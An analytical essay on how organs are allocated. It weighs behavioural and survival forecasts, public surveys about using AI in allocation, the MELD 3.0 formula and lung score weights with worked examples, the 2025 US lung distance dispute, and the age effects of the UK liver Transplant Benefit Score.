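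They imagine two patients with liver failure who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver in the first year, and who differ only in the cause. Patient N's risk comes from immune factors, while patient B's comes from being unlikely to take the anti-rejection drugs. Policy already uses predicted outcomes, and behaviour affects outcomes, so a policy that counts N's risk should also count B's unless the two causes differ morally. A patient who would have kept the liver longer loses just as much whether it goes to N or B.

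Existing scores may already take patients' behaviour into account indirectly. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score includes hepatitis C status, which can reflect past drug injection as well as the biology of the virus. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that trying to separate behaviour from biology is worthwhile only if the difference matters morally.

One objection is that this punishes B for something B has not done. A patient who dies waiting for a liver never gets the chance to take the tablets, and addiction can weaken a person's control over drinking. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues largely accept that nobody can justly hold patients responsible in advance, but their argument doesn't depend on blame. N has done nothing wrong either but still loses priority, because the liver would probably do less good.

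That is a good answer to the charge of punishment. However, the example leaves out that B and the transplant team may be able to reduce B's risk. Simpler prescriptions, reminders or treatment for addiction might help, whereas N can do little about an immune response. It seems reasonable to require a centre to offer B that help before it lowers B's priority.

Their comparison with other fields is weaker. Doctors already use forecasts of behaviour when they prescribe opioids or detain psychiatric patients, but often to protect the patient, and the stakes are usually lower than in allocating a liver. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also acknowledge that no peer-reviewed research has validated the opioid tools now in use in the US, so the fact that doctors tolerate such forecasts is a poor reason to trust them.

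### How good the forecasts are

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite an early machine-learning model by Lee and colleagues that predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant. On outside data, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.692, which means it would rate a patient who later drank harmfully as higher risk than one who did not about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues put the AUC of MELD, the score used to rank liver patients, at roughly 0.7. They argue that if MELD is accurate enough for that purpose, accuracy is no reason to exclude behaviour.

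But mistakes in MELD are easier to correct than mistakes in a forecast of drinking, despite the similar AUCs. Centres keep updating MELD with fresh blood results, so a score that is too low can rise in time. A forecast of drinking after a transplant can be tested only in patients who get one. The Lee model had a positive predictive value of 0.82, which means that 18 of every 100 patients it flagged did not go on to drink harmfully. If those patients had lost their place because of the forecast, nobody would have found out that it was wrong.

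Forecasts can also disadvantage a group even when group membership is not an input. If poor patients miss doses because they can't pay for the drugs or get time off work, a model trained on missed doses will lower the priority of poor patients. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues reply that biological forecasts share this problem, since some studies suggest that certain transplants fail more often in African American patients. They would drop predictors strongly tied to ethnicity and monitor the results for each group. The bias could still be worse in behavioural forecasts, because behaviour depends so much on money and circumstances.

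*Epistemic Authority and Trust in Shared Decision Making About Organ Transplantation* (Parker and Chin, 2020) bases its criticism on current practice at US centres. The best available screening tool, the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation, can predict episodes of rejection and breakdowns in a patient's support. It has not reliably predicted survival in any group, and its designers tested it mainly on white, well-educated patients. Parker and Chin also cite research in which African American patients were more likely than others to be judged "psychologically unfit" for a transplant.

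In another of their examples, Black candidates received liver transplants at a lower rate than white candidates when allocation depended partly on clinicians' subjective judgements, and the gap disappeared after MELD was introduced. This is evidence against relying on private impressions of a patient's character, but it also gives some support to Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, because a published forecast that outsiders can audit may be fairer than an unrecorded hunch.

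### Drinkers who gained a great deal

Many liver centres used to refuse patients who had not been sober for six months. French centres waived this rule for people with severe alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver that often kills within months. According to Parker and Chin, six-month survival was more than 50 percentage points higher with a transplant. Few recipients went back to drinking, and their drinking did not cancel the long-term benefit.

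The patient who will do best after a transplant is not always the one who gains most from it. Suppose a drinker has a 25% chance of surviving six months without a transplant and a 75% chance with one, while another patient's chance would rise from 90% to 95%. The transplant would add 50 percentage points to the drinker's chance of survival and 5 to the other patient's. A forecast of relapse should lower the 75% figure, but the gains would be equal only if it fell to 30%. The comparison could change over several years, so a transplant centre would also need long-term survival figures.

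The French results undermine a fixed six-month rule, but they don't show that screening is useless. The teams chose patients with supportive families and a commitment to stop drinking, which probably helps to explain why so few relapsed.

Parker and Chin would still let centres turn away people whose social problems are obvious and insurmountable, and they think it reasonable for guidelines to recommend abstinence and adherence. But they want centres to trust a patient's assurances unless rigorous evidence shows that a transplant would do little good. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues would allow a forecast once it is about as accurate as current methods and has reasonable safeguards against discrimination. Parker and Chin have the better case for now, because the tools so far are one preliminary alcohol model and a screening tool that doesn't predict survival, but a well-tested model could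 change that.

### Social support

In *A National Survey of Transplant Social Workers on Social Support Assessment*, 90.7% of US respondents said their centre requires at least one support person before listing a patient. The requirement exists because somebody has to drive the patient home, notice a fever and help with a complicated set of drugs. The argument is especially strong for young children, who can't manage their own treatment.

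Centres do not always apply the support requirement consistently. Of the social workers whose centres require a support plan, 83.6% said they never make exceptions in their own assessments. Yet 60.3% of participants said their centre had listed patients after a social worker advised against it because of inadequate support. So a patient's chances of being listed may depend on who at the centre takes up their case.

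Berry, Daniels and Ladin reviewed the evidence linking social support to transplant results in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2019 and found it insufficient. They concluded that lack of support alone should not keep anyone from a life-saving transplant, as *Social support criteria in vascularized composite allotransplantation versus solid organ transplantation* explains. They also thought the criterion gave too much weight to efficient use of organs and too little to equity. One difficulty is that clinicians mean different things by support, including money, encouragement and practical help. A 2021 study found that patients with more support took their drugs more reliably, but it did not establish whether relatives helped by lifting their mood or by managing their tablets.

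If what matters is that the patient takes the tablets, a nurse or a paid carer could replace a relative. *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation*, which discusses the same kind of rule for pig hearts, points out that some centres require several carers, available around the clock for weeks or months. A devoted family living on hourly wages may be unable to promise that. *Decision Making in the Context of Paediatric Solid Organ Transplantation Medicine* makes a similar point about children and suggests improving the support instead of excluding the child. Better support would cost money, and where it is missing, a centre still has to consider the real risk that the organ will fail.

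### Quality of life

A transplant can improve a patient's life as well as extend it. A new kidney, for example, can free a patient from needing dialysis several times a week. A score that counted only survival would ignore this benefit, so quality of life is relevant, at least where the transplant would change it.

Counting how good a patient's life would be overall can put disabled patients at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose two people would each gain ten years from a liver, and one of them uses a wheelchair. If an assessor rates life in a wheelchair at 0.8 of full health, the disabled patient gains only eight "quality-adjusted" years and loses the liver because of an unrelated disability. People without a disability also tend to rate life with one lower than disabled people do. A policy could avoid much of this problem by counting only the improvement that the organ brings, as reported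 by patients who have had the transplant. Even then, a disability that limits how much a patient can improve might lower their priority.

### What people say in surveys

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed UK adults in 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 200 people and excluded 28 who failed an attention check. The remaining 172 decided whether each of 13 facts about a liver patient should raise the patient's priority, lower it or make no difference.

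| Fact about the patient | Share who would give priority for it |
|---|---|
| Higher predicted chance of survival | 92.9% |
| Better predicted adherence to medication | 78.6% |
| Lower predicted alcohol use | 76.5% |
| Lower predicted criminality | 24.7% |
| Higher predicted contribution to society | 21.2% |

Most also wanted to count urgency, youth and quality of life. Most thought that social disadvantage and female gender were irrelevant.

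In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of two patients, both twice as likely as a rival candidate to lose a liver within six months. When the higher risk came from the patient's immune system, 91.9% of participants agreed that the rival should come first, compared with 69.8% when it came from failure to take medication.

Both versions described an AI forecast that was right 90% of the time, which is far better than anyone has shown for adherence in transplant patients. In both, the forecast came from a genetic test, which is an odd way to predict whether someone will take their medication. People who accept this hypothetical tool would not necessarily accept a real one with an AUC of 0.69.

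*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a separate paper by Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, reports the same 172 people's answers to questions about AI in general. Using AI to allocate livers was acceptable to 69.2%, and 72.7% said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs. Up to 27.3% might therefore be less likely to donate, and a modest fall in donation could lead to more deaths than a better ranking prevents. The participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency above empathy and the ability to interpret a decision. In a 2023 blog post, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues noted that the survey took place before ChatGPT appeared and that opinions might have changed since.

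### Learning moral weights from choices

Some researchers have tried to turn such opinions into numbers that an algorithm can use. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors. The software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the researchers used public opinion only to choose among them.

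They began by asking 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another paid-task website, which facts a kidney policy morally ought to use and which it ought not to. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour got 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health got 44 in favour and 9 against.

A new group of 289 people then compared imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This makes eight kinds of patient, and everyone judged all 28 possible pairs. The survey took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a pair.

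The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score p and predicts that someone will pick patient A over patient B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The healthy 30-year-old who drank rarely got a score of 1, and the same person with skin cancer in remission got 0.236. The model predicts that people would choose the healthy patient 1 / 1.236, or 81%, of the time. The scores measure how predictable the choice is, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that a patient's life is worth four times as much.

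In 20 simulations of a five-year exchange, the weighted and unweighted programs both matched about 62% of pairs. But the weighted program matched the top-ranked kind of patient almost twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood group O.

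Freedman and colleagues also found that the size of the weights hardly mattered as long as their order stayed the same. The model predicts that people would choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old light drinker only about 60% of the time. But in a tie between the two, the program would always choose the 30-year-old, so the views of the other 40% would have no effect. The researchers did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and they wanted patients, donors, surgeons and medical experts to help set any weights that were used.

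Ten of the 20 people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent, and that a quick survey can miss. Many studies in this field use linear models, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results, so a second child adds as much as the first. One interviewee rejected this because losing a parent is an enormous harm however many children there are. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, or counted children only if they were young.

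Four people also changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining their reasons, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. One chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Two of the three comparisons came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers, so people would probably have been more consistent on easier cases. Still, a model trained on someone's first answer will learn the wrong view if they change their mind after thinking it through.

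A more flexible model could fit these rules better, but it would be harder to understand, and people would still have to decide whose rules it should follow. Thirteen of the interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

### What agreement can justify

Public agreement matters in allocation because the public supplies the organs. If most people find a rule repugnant, imposing it may be undemocratic and may reduce donation. Policy-makers can use surveys to detect such opposition before they write the rule.

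People's preferences about who should receive a kidney don't determine whether a medical forecast is accurate. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, people penalised heavy drinking more than skin cancer in remission, but the survey didn't give them the prognosis for either. Some may have thought that drinkers' kidneys fail sooner, which researchers could check against medical records. Others may have thought that drinkers deserve a kidney less, which no medical record could confirm or refute. A weight for drinking learned from their choices would combine both beliefs.

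Majority support does not make a rule fair to the people who lose by it. Most participants in the US studies rejected using race, but using it would have been just as wrong if they had approved. The wording of a survey also matters. When Freedman and colleagues asked people to name their own criteria, nine wanted to use criminal records and four did not. Most of the UK sample, who chose from a list, called past crime irrelevant. The surveys also differed in country and organ, so neither result settles what a transplant policy should do about crime.

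A model could be trained on past allocation decisions instead of survey answers. The UK participants were split on whether to do this or to program explicit aims. Past decisions at least had real consequences for the people who made them. But they include every case in which a centre wrongly judged a patient "psychologically unfit", and a model that imitated them would repeat those mistakes.

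## How allocation scores rank patients

An allocation score combines the facts about a patient that policy-makers have agreed may count into a single number, and software ranks patients by that number. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. It is harder to decide beforehand what the score should predict, over what period, which variables to include and how much weight to give each one.

Changing only the time horizon of a risk score can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose patient P has a 30% risk of dying within 90 days and a 40% risk within a year, because people who survive the first weeks of P's illness usually recover. Patient Q has a slower disease, with a 10% risk within 90 days and a 60% risk within a year. A score that predicts 90-day risk ranks P first, while one that predicts one-year risk ranks Q first, even if both predictions are perfectly accurate.

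US policy uses different time periods for different organs. The liver score, MELD, estimates the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant and does not include how long the patient would live with one. The lung score includes expected survival over one year on the waiting list and over five years after a transplant. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score also includes expected survival both on the waiting list and after a transplant.

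### MELD 3.0, term by term

Researchers developed MELD in 2001, and OPTN put it into liver policy in 2002 and added sodium in 2016. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, according to OPTN's *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*. To develop this version, researchers used the records of everyone who joined the US liver list from January 2016 to December 2018, according to the paper *MELD 3.0*. They fitted Cox models to survival in the 90 days after registration. These models relate a patient's characteristics to the rate at which an event, such as death, happens.

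For a patient who registered as an adult, the formula is as follows, with B for bilirubin, S for sodium, C for creatinine and A for albumin:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 9.09 × ln INR + 4.56 × ln B + (137 − S) × (0.82 − 0.24 × ln B) + 11.14 × ln C + (3.5 − A) × (1.85 − 1.83 × ln C), plus 1.33 if the patient is female

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a failing liver doesn't clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. The system rounds the result to a whole number between 6 and 40. It also limits the inputs, for example by counting creatinine as at most 3.0 mg/dL, down from 4.0 in the previous version.

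"Ln" is the natural logarithm, so equal ratios add equal points. If sodium is normal, doubling bilirubin adds 3.2 points, whether it rises from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. The two terms that multiply variables together keep the score from fully counting overlapping signs of illness. For example, low sodium adds fewer points when bilirubin is already high.

In OPTN's calculator guide, the MELD 3.0 formula for patients aged 12 to 17 at registration ends in 7.33 instead of 6 because all of them get the extra 1.33 points. The guide also prints an additional albumin term, apparently a misprint, that is not in the adult formula in Rad At Hand's *MELD 3.0 Calculator*.

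Here is the calculation for an invented male patient:

| Input | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 6.00 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 6.32 |
| Sodium, less its overlap with bilirubin | 132 mmol/L | 2.44 |
| INR | 1.8 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 1.2 mg/dL | 2.03 |
| Albumin, less its overlap with creatinine | 2.8 g/dL | 1.06 |
| Total | | 23.19, rounded to 23 |

If the recorded sex is changed to female and everything else stays the same, the total becomes 24.52, which rounds to 25. The term is worth 1.33 points, but rounding moves this patient up by two, as it will for about a third of women. Her centre must also enter new blood results every week once her score reaches 25.

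### Why women get 1.33 points

Older versions of MELD underestimated how ill women were. Women often had lower creatinine than men with equally severe disease, and the older models did not fully account for women's smaller bodies, according to UPMC (2025), a hospital system in Pittsburgh. People with less muscle produce less creatinine, so a woman's result can make her kidneys seem healthier than they are. In the worked example, a man would need a creatinine of about 1.37 instead of 1.2 to gain the same 1.33 points.

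The sex term is based on an average, so a muscular woman receives it and a slight man doesn't. Using race in estimates of kidney function raises a similar objection, although sex is a much better guide to muscle than race is. The term also doesn't solve the problem of fitting a large donor liver into a small patient. According to OPTN's advice to patients, the hospital reports an adult's sex for this purpose after consulting the patient, and the entry may differ from the patient's sex at birth.

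In an early analysis reported by MDedge, Kwong and colleagues compared the 12 months before MELD 3.0 with the 12 months after. Women's share of new liver registrations rose from 40.4% to 43.7%. A higher score may have encouraged centres to list more women, but this figure doesn't show whether equally ill men and women now have the same chance of a transplant.

### Adding up a lung score

MELD measures only urgency, while the US lung composite allocation score adds points for several aims that can conflict. Each part of the score has a weight, which is the maximum points it can give, and a rating scale, which turns a fact about the patient into a share of those points. The patient's total is the sum of weight × rating over all parts. The weights below come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* and include a change made by emergency action in 2025.

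| Part of the score | What earns points | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Short expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival | Long expected survival over five years after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access | Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
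| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Under the new weights, the factors other than placement efficiency total 85 points instead of 90, with each reduced by the same proportion.

Two hypothetical adults are candidates for the same donor organ. Candidate F is sicker and harder to match but far from the donor, while Candidate N is nearby. Neither has donated an organ, so neither gets access points.

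| Part of the score | F's rating | N's rating | F, old weights | N, old weights | F, new weights | N, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.40 | 0.28 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Expected survival | 0.60 | 0.68 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| Biological disadvantage | 0.40 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.70 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Total | | | 38.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 40.5 |

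F gets the first offer under the old weights and N gets it under the new ones, although no patient's health has changed. No medical study could determine which order is right, because that depends on how much extra travel is worth accepting to reach a sicker patient.

The rating scales matter as much as the weights. For urgency, the lung score uses what OPTN calls a "base 25" curve. A candidate who is a fraction x of the way up the urgency range gets (25^x − 1) / 24 of the points, so someone halfway up gets a sixth of them, compared with half on a linear scale. The steep curve reserves most of the urgency points for the sickest candidates, and a committee could change the order of many patients by flattening it without changing the published weights.

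### The dispute over distance

Out-of-sequence allocation of lungs rose after the composite score came into use in 2023, a correlation HRSA pointed out in October 2025. The next month, OPTN (2025) reported that the number of centres in each match run had grown by 50%. The proposed explanation was that OPO staff are more likely to abandon a list with many distant centres near the top because it is slow to work through. Giving nearby patients extra points would leave fewer centres to call.

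The OPTN Board asked its Lung Transplantation Committee for a remedy. The committee had reasons to be cautious. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the composite score. HRSA staff replied that nobody could credit those improvements to the score alone.

The committee had simulations of three new distance scales, which OPTN (2025) summarised after its meeting on 17 November. Distances are in nautical miles.

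| Distance scale | Efficiency weight | Median centres among the first 25 patients | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scale | 10% | 16 | Baseline |
| 1: points fall to half between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| 2: points fall to a quarter between 400 and 1,000 miles | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| 3: as scale 2, with full points for the first 100 miles | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

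Each new scale cut the median journey by about 100 miles, which saves flights and staff time. But the first 25 patients were spread across only two fewer centres, so the number of calls would fall only slightly. One committee member argued that distance was not the bottleneck. Each centre gets an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient whose turn comes, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours wherever their hospitals are.

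HRSA's best evidence was that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 rules had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where they had changed little. This makes it more likely that the 2023 rules contributed to the problem, but it doesn't show that a 15% weight would fix it. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the national data, warned that the change could make compliance worse, because short patients and those with blood type O would lose access and their centres might try to compensate by accepting more organs out of sequence.

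Out-of-sequence allocation was also already falling. Twelve committee members voted to leave the weight unchanged while they watched the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change. Nine picked the second scale with a 15% weight, and three abstained.

Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency action. OPTN's summary of the meeting (2025) notes that weights above 15% had been associated with more deaths on the waiting list. The Board knew that compliance was improving but wanted the improvement to last under less scrutiny. OPTN (2026) later described the change as a response to HRSA's direction.

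Patient groups objected to the change and to how it was made. In a February 2026 letter, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations wrote that the Board had overridden a unanimous expert committee without consulting the public, and that the modelling showed the change would increase deaths on the waiting list. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, joined the campaign. According to the foundation, the society held that a major policy change needs rigorous evidence both that a problem exists and that the remedy works, and that OPTN had shown neither.

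The complaint about process is the stronger one. It is hard to see why a problem that was already shrinking needed an emergency vote, particularly when the new weights did not take effect until May 2026, almost six months later, which left time for a consultation first. The claim about deaths goes further than the modelling, which found a slight rise that could be due to chance. That finding is weak reassurance, though, because the SRTR representative pointed out that too few patients die on the list for a short study to detect a modest increase, and that patients who wait longer may reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of deaths would miss.

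Later work supports the concern about blood type. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that patients with blood type O lose more priority than others under policies that emphasise distance, according to RT Magazine's report on their study in the medical journal *CHEST*. OPTN's simulation had shown little change in how often these patients received a transplant. Both results can be right, since a patient can drop several places and still get an organ later.

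The change was in force but provisional in August 2026. Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026), and the Board's agenda for 20 August lists no vote on lungs (OPTN, 2026). The emergency rule expires in about May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. OPTN expects the new weight to improve compliance but not to end out-of-sequence allocation.

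### What a simulation can test

A simulator replays past donors and patients under different rules. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) describes one for adult hearts, built from US records. When a donor arrives, the policy under test ranks the waiting patients. One model, trained on 756,299 past pairings of donor and patient, estimates whether the first patient's centre would accept the heart. If the centre refuses, the simulator tries the next patient. A second model predicts how long the transplanted heart would last, and a third predicts how long the patient would survive without it. Meanwhile, patients join the list, become sicker or die. The researchers can run two policies on the same donors and compare the years of life gained.

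The three models vary in accuracy. The acceptance model has an AUC of 0.895. The model that predicts how long a heart will last has a concordance of 0.600, meaning it correctly predicts which of two hearts will last longer only 60% of the time. The simulator can therefore predict whether surgeons will accept a heart much better than it can predict how much the transplant will benefit the patient.

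A simulator also lacks data on what would have happened under other rules. If a patient received a heart in reality but not in the simulation, there is no record of how their illness would have developed without it. Anagnostides and colleagues assume that such patients remain stable. This probably makes extra waiting look safer than it is, and the problem grows the more the new policy differs from the old one.

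Even with perfect medical forecasts, a simulation can be wrong because clinicians respond to the rules. The 2018 US heart rules base a patient's urgency partly on treatment and give a higher status to patients on a temporary mechanical pump. Anagnostides and colleagues quote an earlier prediction by Shore and colleagues that doctors would therefore use these pumps more. Suppose a simulation uses the past rate of 10 pump patients in every 100 and forecasts a one-week wait for them. If doctors give pumps to 30 under the new rules, three times as many pump patients will be near the top of the list, and the forecast will be wrong.

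A more basic limitation of the lung simulations was that they could not predict whether OPO staff would follow the match run more often, which was the Board's reason for the change. When a committee member asked about this on 13 November, an attendee replied that non-compliance involves unpredictable human behaviour, according to OPTN (2025). The modellers counted centres near the top of the list as a substitute. The simulations therefore gave a rough estimate of how much the change might harm patients, but no direct estimate of its intended benefit.

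HRSA suggested checking the real results after about two months. When a committee member asked what would happen if the change had harmed a group of patients by then, an attendee answered that OPTN could withdraw it or adjust another part of the policy. An early check could work for journey times and compliance, which staff can measure quickly, but it is much less convincing for deaths because the numbers are small. In June 2026, HRSA was still developing public dashboards showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ (OPTN, 2026).

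MELD 3.0's developers used the Liver Simulated Allocation Model, a program for testing US liver allocation rules, to estimate what would happen if the new score replaced the old one. Changes in doctors' behaviour were less likely to make this forecast wrong, because most of the score's inputs are laboratory results, which doctors can't change just by choosing a different treatment.

### When the score misses its aim

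A score can fail to reflect the goal it was designed to serve. The heart rules, for example, aim to give priority to the patients in most danger, but two equally sick patients can get different statuses because one doctor chose a pump and another chose drugs.

A proposed replacement, the US Candidate Risk Score, uses five laboratory variables and four devices. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a test in which Grace Lyden and colleagues re-sorted the match runs for 45,530 donor hearts using the new score. The new score moved sicker patients to the top. Of the patients it ranked first, 15.7% died within six weeks if they had no transplant, compared with 11.2% under the existing rules.

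Sorting old lists again is a simpler test than a full simulation because it requires no guesses about who would accept an offer, but it can't show how many lives a policy would save. William Parker, a co-author, called the result "strongly suggestive" that the new policy would save more lives. However, the patients in most danger before a transplant are often also the most likely to die after one. Four of the nine inputs are still devices, so doctors could still raise a patient's rank somewhat through treatment.

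The lung score has a different gap, which affects patients who are hard to match for more than one reason. Its biology points are meant to help patients who can use few donors, with separate points for blood type, antibodies and height. The score adds these points together and gives nothing extra for the combination, even though the disadvantages multiply. If 45% of donors have a suitable blood type for a patient and 20% are a suitable size, only about 9% are likely to be suitable in both ways. The SRTR representative raised this problem for short patients with blood type O, and noted that short patients are disproportionately women. The 2025 change left these patients slightly worse off by shrinking all the biology points.

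MELD fits its stated aim more closely because it predicts death on the waiting list. Some patients, such as those with liver cancer, face risks that their blood results don't reveal, so they need exception points.

### How the public helped to write the kidney rules

The US kidney rules of 2014 were developed much more slowly and openly than the lung change. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) traces their history using David Robinson's research. Robinson read the policy documents and interviewed 10 experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee that designed the rules.

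The redesign began in 2003 because the old rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient who would not live long enough to use it fully, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would soon need another. Early proposals aimed to maximize the years of life gained. A 2008 version would have favoured younger patients throughout and greatly disadvantaged older ones.

The next proposal reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the patients with the longest life expectancy and matched the other 80% by age, with donor and recipient no more than 15 years apart. This gave older patients a better chance, but the federal government objected that using age so explicitly would break the Age Discrimination Act. A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, pointed out that healthy habits had kept their own kidneys working for longer,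 and that they would now be placed lower on the list because they were older. The final rules, announced in late 2014, dropped age matching for most kidneys.

It is hard to tell how much public input changed the outcome. The patient's argument supported the same conclusion as the government's legal objection, which might have been enough by itself. Robinson concludes that public input helped to build agreement but that legal and political authorities set its limits. Still, the patient identified an unfairness that a model of life-years would not have revealed, because the model had no variable for how people had looked after themselves.

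Consultation after a decision can also produce useful information, but it is easier to ignore. Many comments on the lung change repeat a template from the Lung Transplant Foundation, so their number mostly reflects how well the campaign organised. One recipient from Washington State added to the template that she had waited two years, partly because she needed small lungs, and that she feared people like her would now wait longer.

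Robinson also found that participants in the kidney debate concentrated on fairness between age groups and paid little attention to the boundaries of the areas where organs were shared. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung that became available just across the border in New Jersey would go to a patient there, even one less ill than she was. The United Network for Organ Sharing then replaced the fixed areas with circles around each donor hospital, and the composite score later replaced the circles for lungs. In November 2025, the Lung Committee's vice chair worried that giving distance more weight would move the system back towards the circles.

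## The UK liver scheme: what its score did and who could change it

On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) began ranking most adults on the UK liver list by how much longer each could expect to live with the donor's liver than without it. Until then, each centre had chosen among its own patients, usually by need. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* listed two expected gains, more years of life from the same livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. A working group had compared several ways of offering livers and recommended this one in November 2014, according to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

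### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) uses two statistical models. M1 estimates how many days of the next five years would pass without a transplant before the patient died or became too ill to stay on the list. M2 estimates how many days of the five years after surgery would pass before the patient died or the offered liver failed. The score is M2 minus M1, so a patient with 900 expected days without the liver and 1,600 with it scores 700. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

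The original version used 21 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis and blood results, and 7 about the donor, including age and diabetes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that centres must keep sending NHSBT fresh patient data so that the ranking reflects the latest results.

Both are Cox models, the type used to develop MELD 3.0. Each starts with a survival curve for a reference patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcoholic liver disease who is not in hospital, and raises it to the power of the patient's hazard ratio. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year on the list, a patient with twice the hazard has a chance of 0.8², or 64%. The patient's expected survival is the area under their curve up to five years.

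The scheme has four models, because patients with liver cancer have their own versions of M1 and M2. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, shows that the cancer versions were based on much less data. Statisticians fitted the original M1 models to 3,859 patients without cancer and 660 with it. They fitted the M2 models to 2,495 transplants in patients without cancer and 430 in patients with it.

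The TBS ranks patients only for livers from donors after brain death (DBD), and only after more urgent groups have been offered the liver. The software then randomly sends 90% of these livers to the TBS list and 10% to a separate list for patients with "variant syndromes", whose illness the usual blood tests don't capture well. That second list is ranked by waiting time. A liver from a donor after circulatory death (DCD) goes first to the local centre, which can choose any of its patients. In the scheme's first 90 months, 2,389 livers went to patients ranked by the TBS, about 36% of all UK liver transplants in that time.

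### What a five-year window leaves out

M2 can never credit a patient with more than five years, however long they would live. Here are two invented patients whose futures, for simplicity, are certain:

| | Patient Y, aged 30 | Patient O, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Years really gained | 27 | 11 |
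| Survival with a transplant, as the score counts it | 5 years | 5 years |
| Years gained, as the score counts them | 2 | 4 |

Y would gain 27 years from the liver and O would gain 11, but the window counts only 2 of Y's years and 4 of O's, so O has twice Y's score and gets the liver. Since most recipients live for at least five years, M2 gives most people similar values, and the ranking depends almost entirely on M1. NHSBT adopted the score to measure benefit, but it therefore behaves much like a measure of urgency.

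A decent argument for giving O the liver anyway is that Y can wait three years, and if another suitable liver comes in that time, both patients live. But this works only if Y's turn comes, and a patient whom the ranking keeps placing behind newly listed older people may wait until they are much sicker. The five-year limit also has a practical basis. The registry has few patients who waited even two years, so a twenty-year forecast would be mostly guesswork.

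### Older patients come first

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (*Lancet Healthy Longevity*, 2024), Attia and colleagues calculated the TBS of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. They used the patients' own ages and blood results, with representative synthetic values for the other inputs. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the usual severity scores, including MELD and its UK counterpart, UKELD, but their median TBS was almost twice as high (1,317 against 706).

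Nearly all of that gap came from M1. Median predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both, at 1,599 and 1,573 days respectively. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

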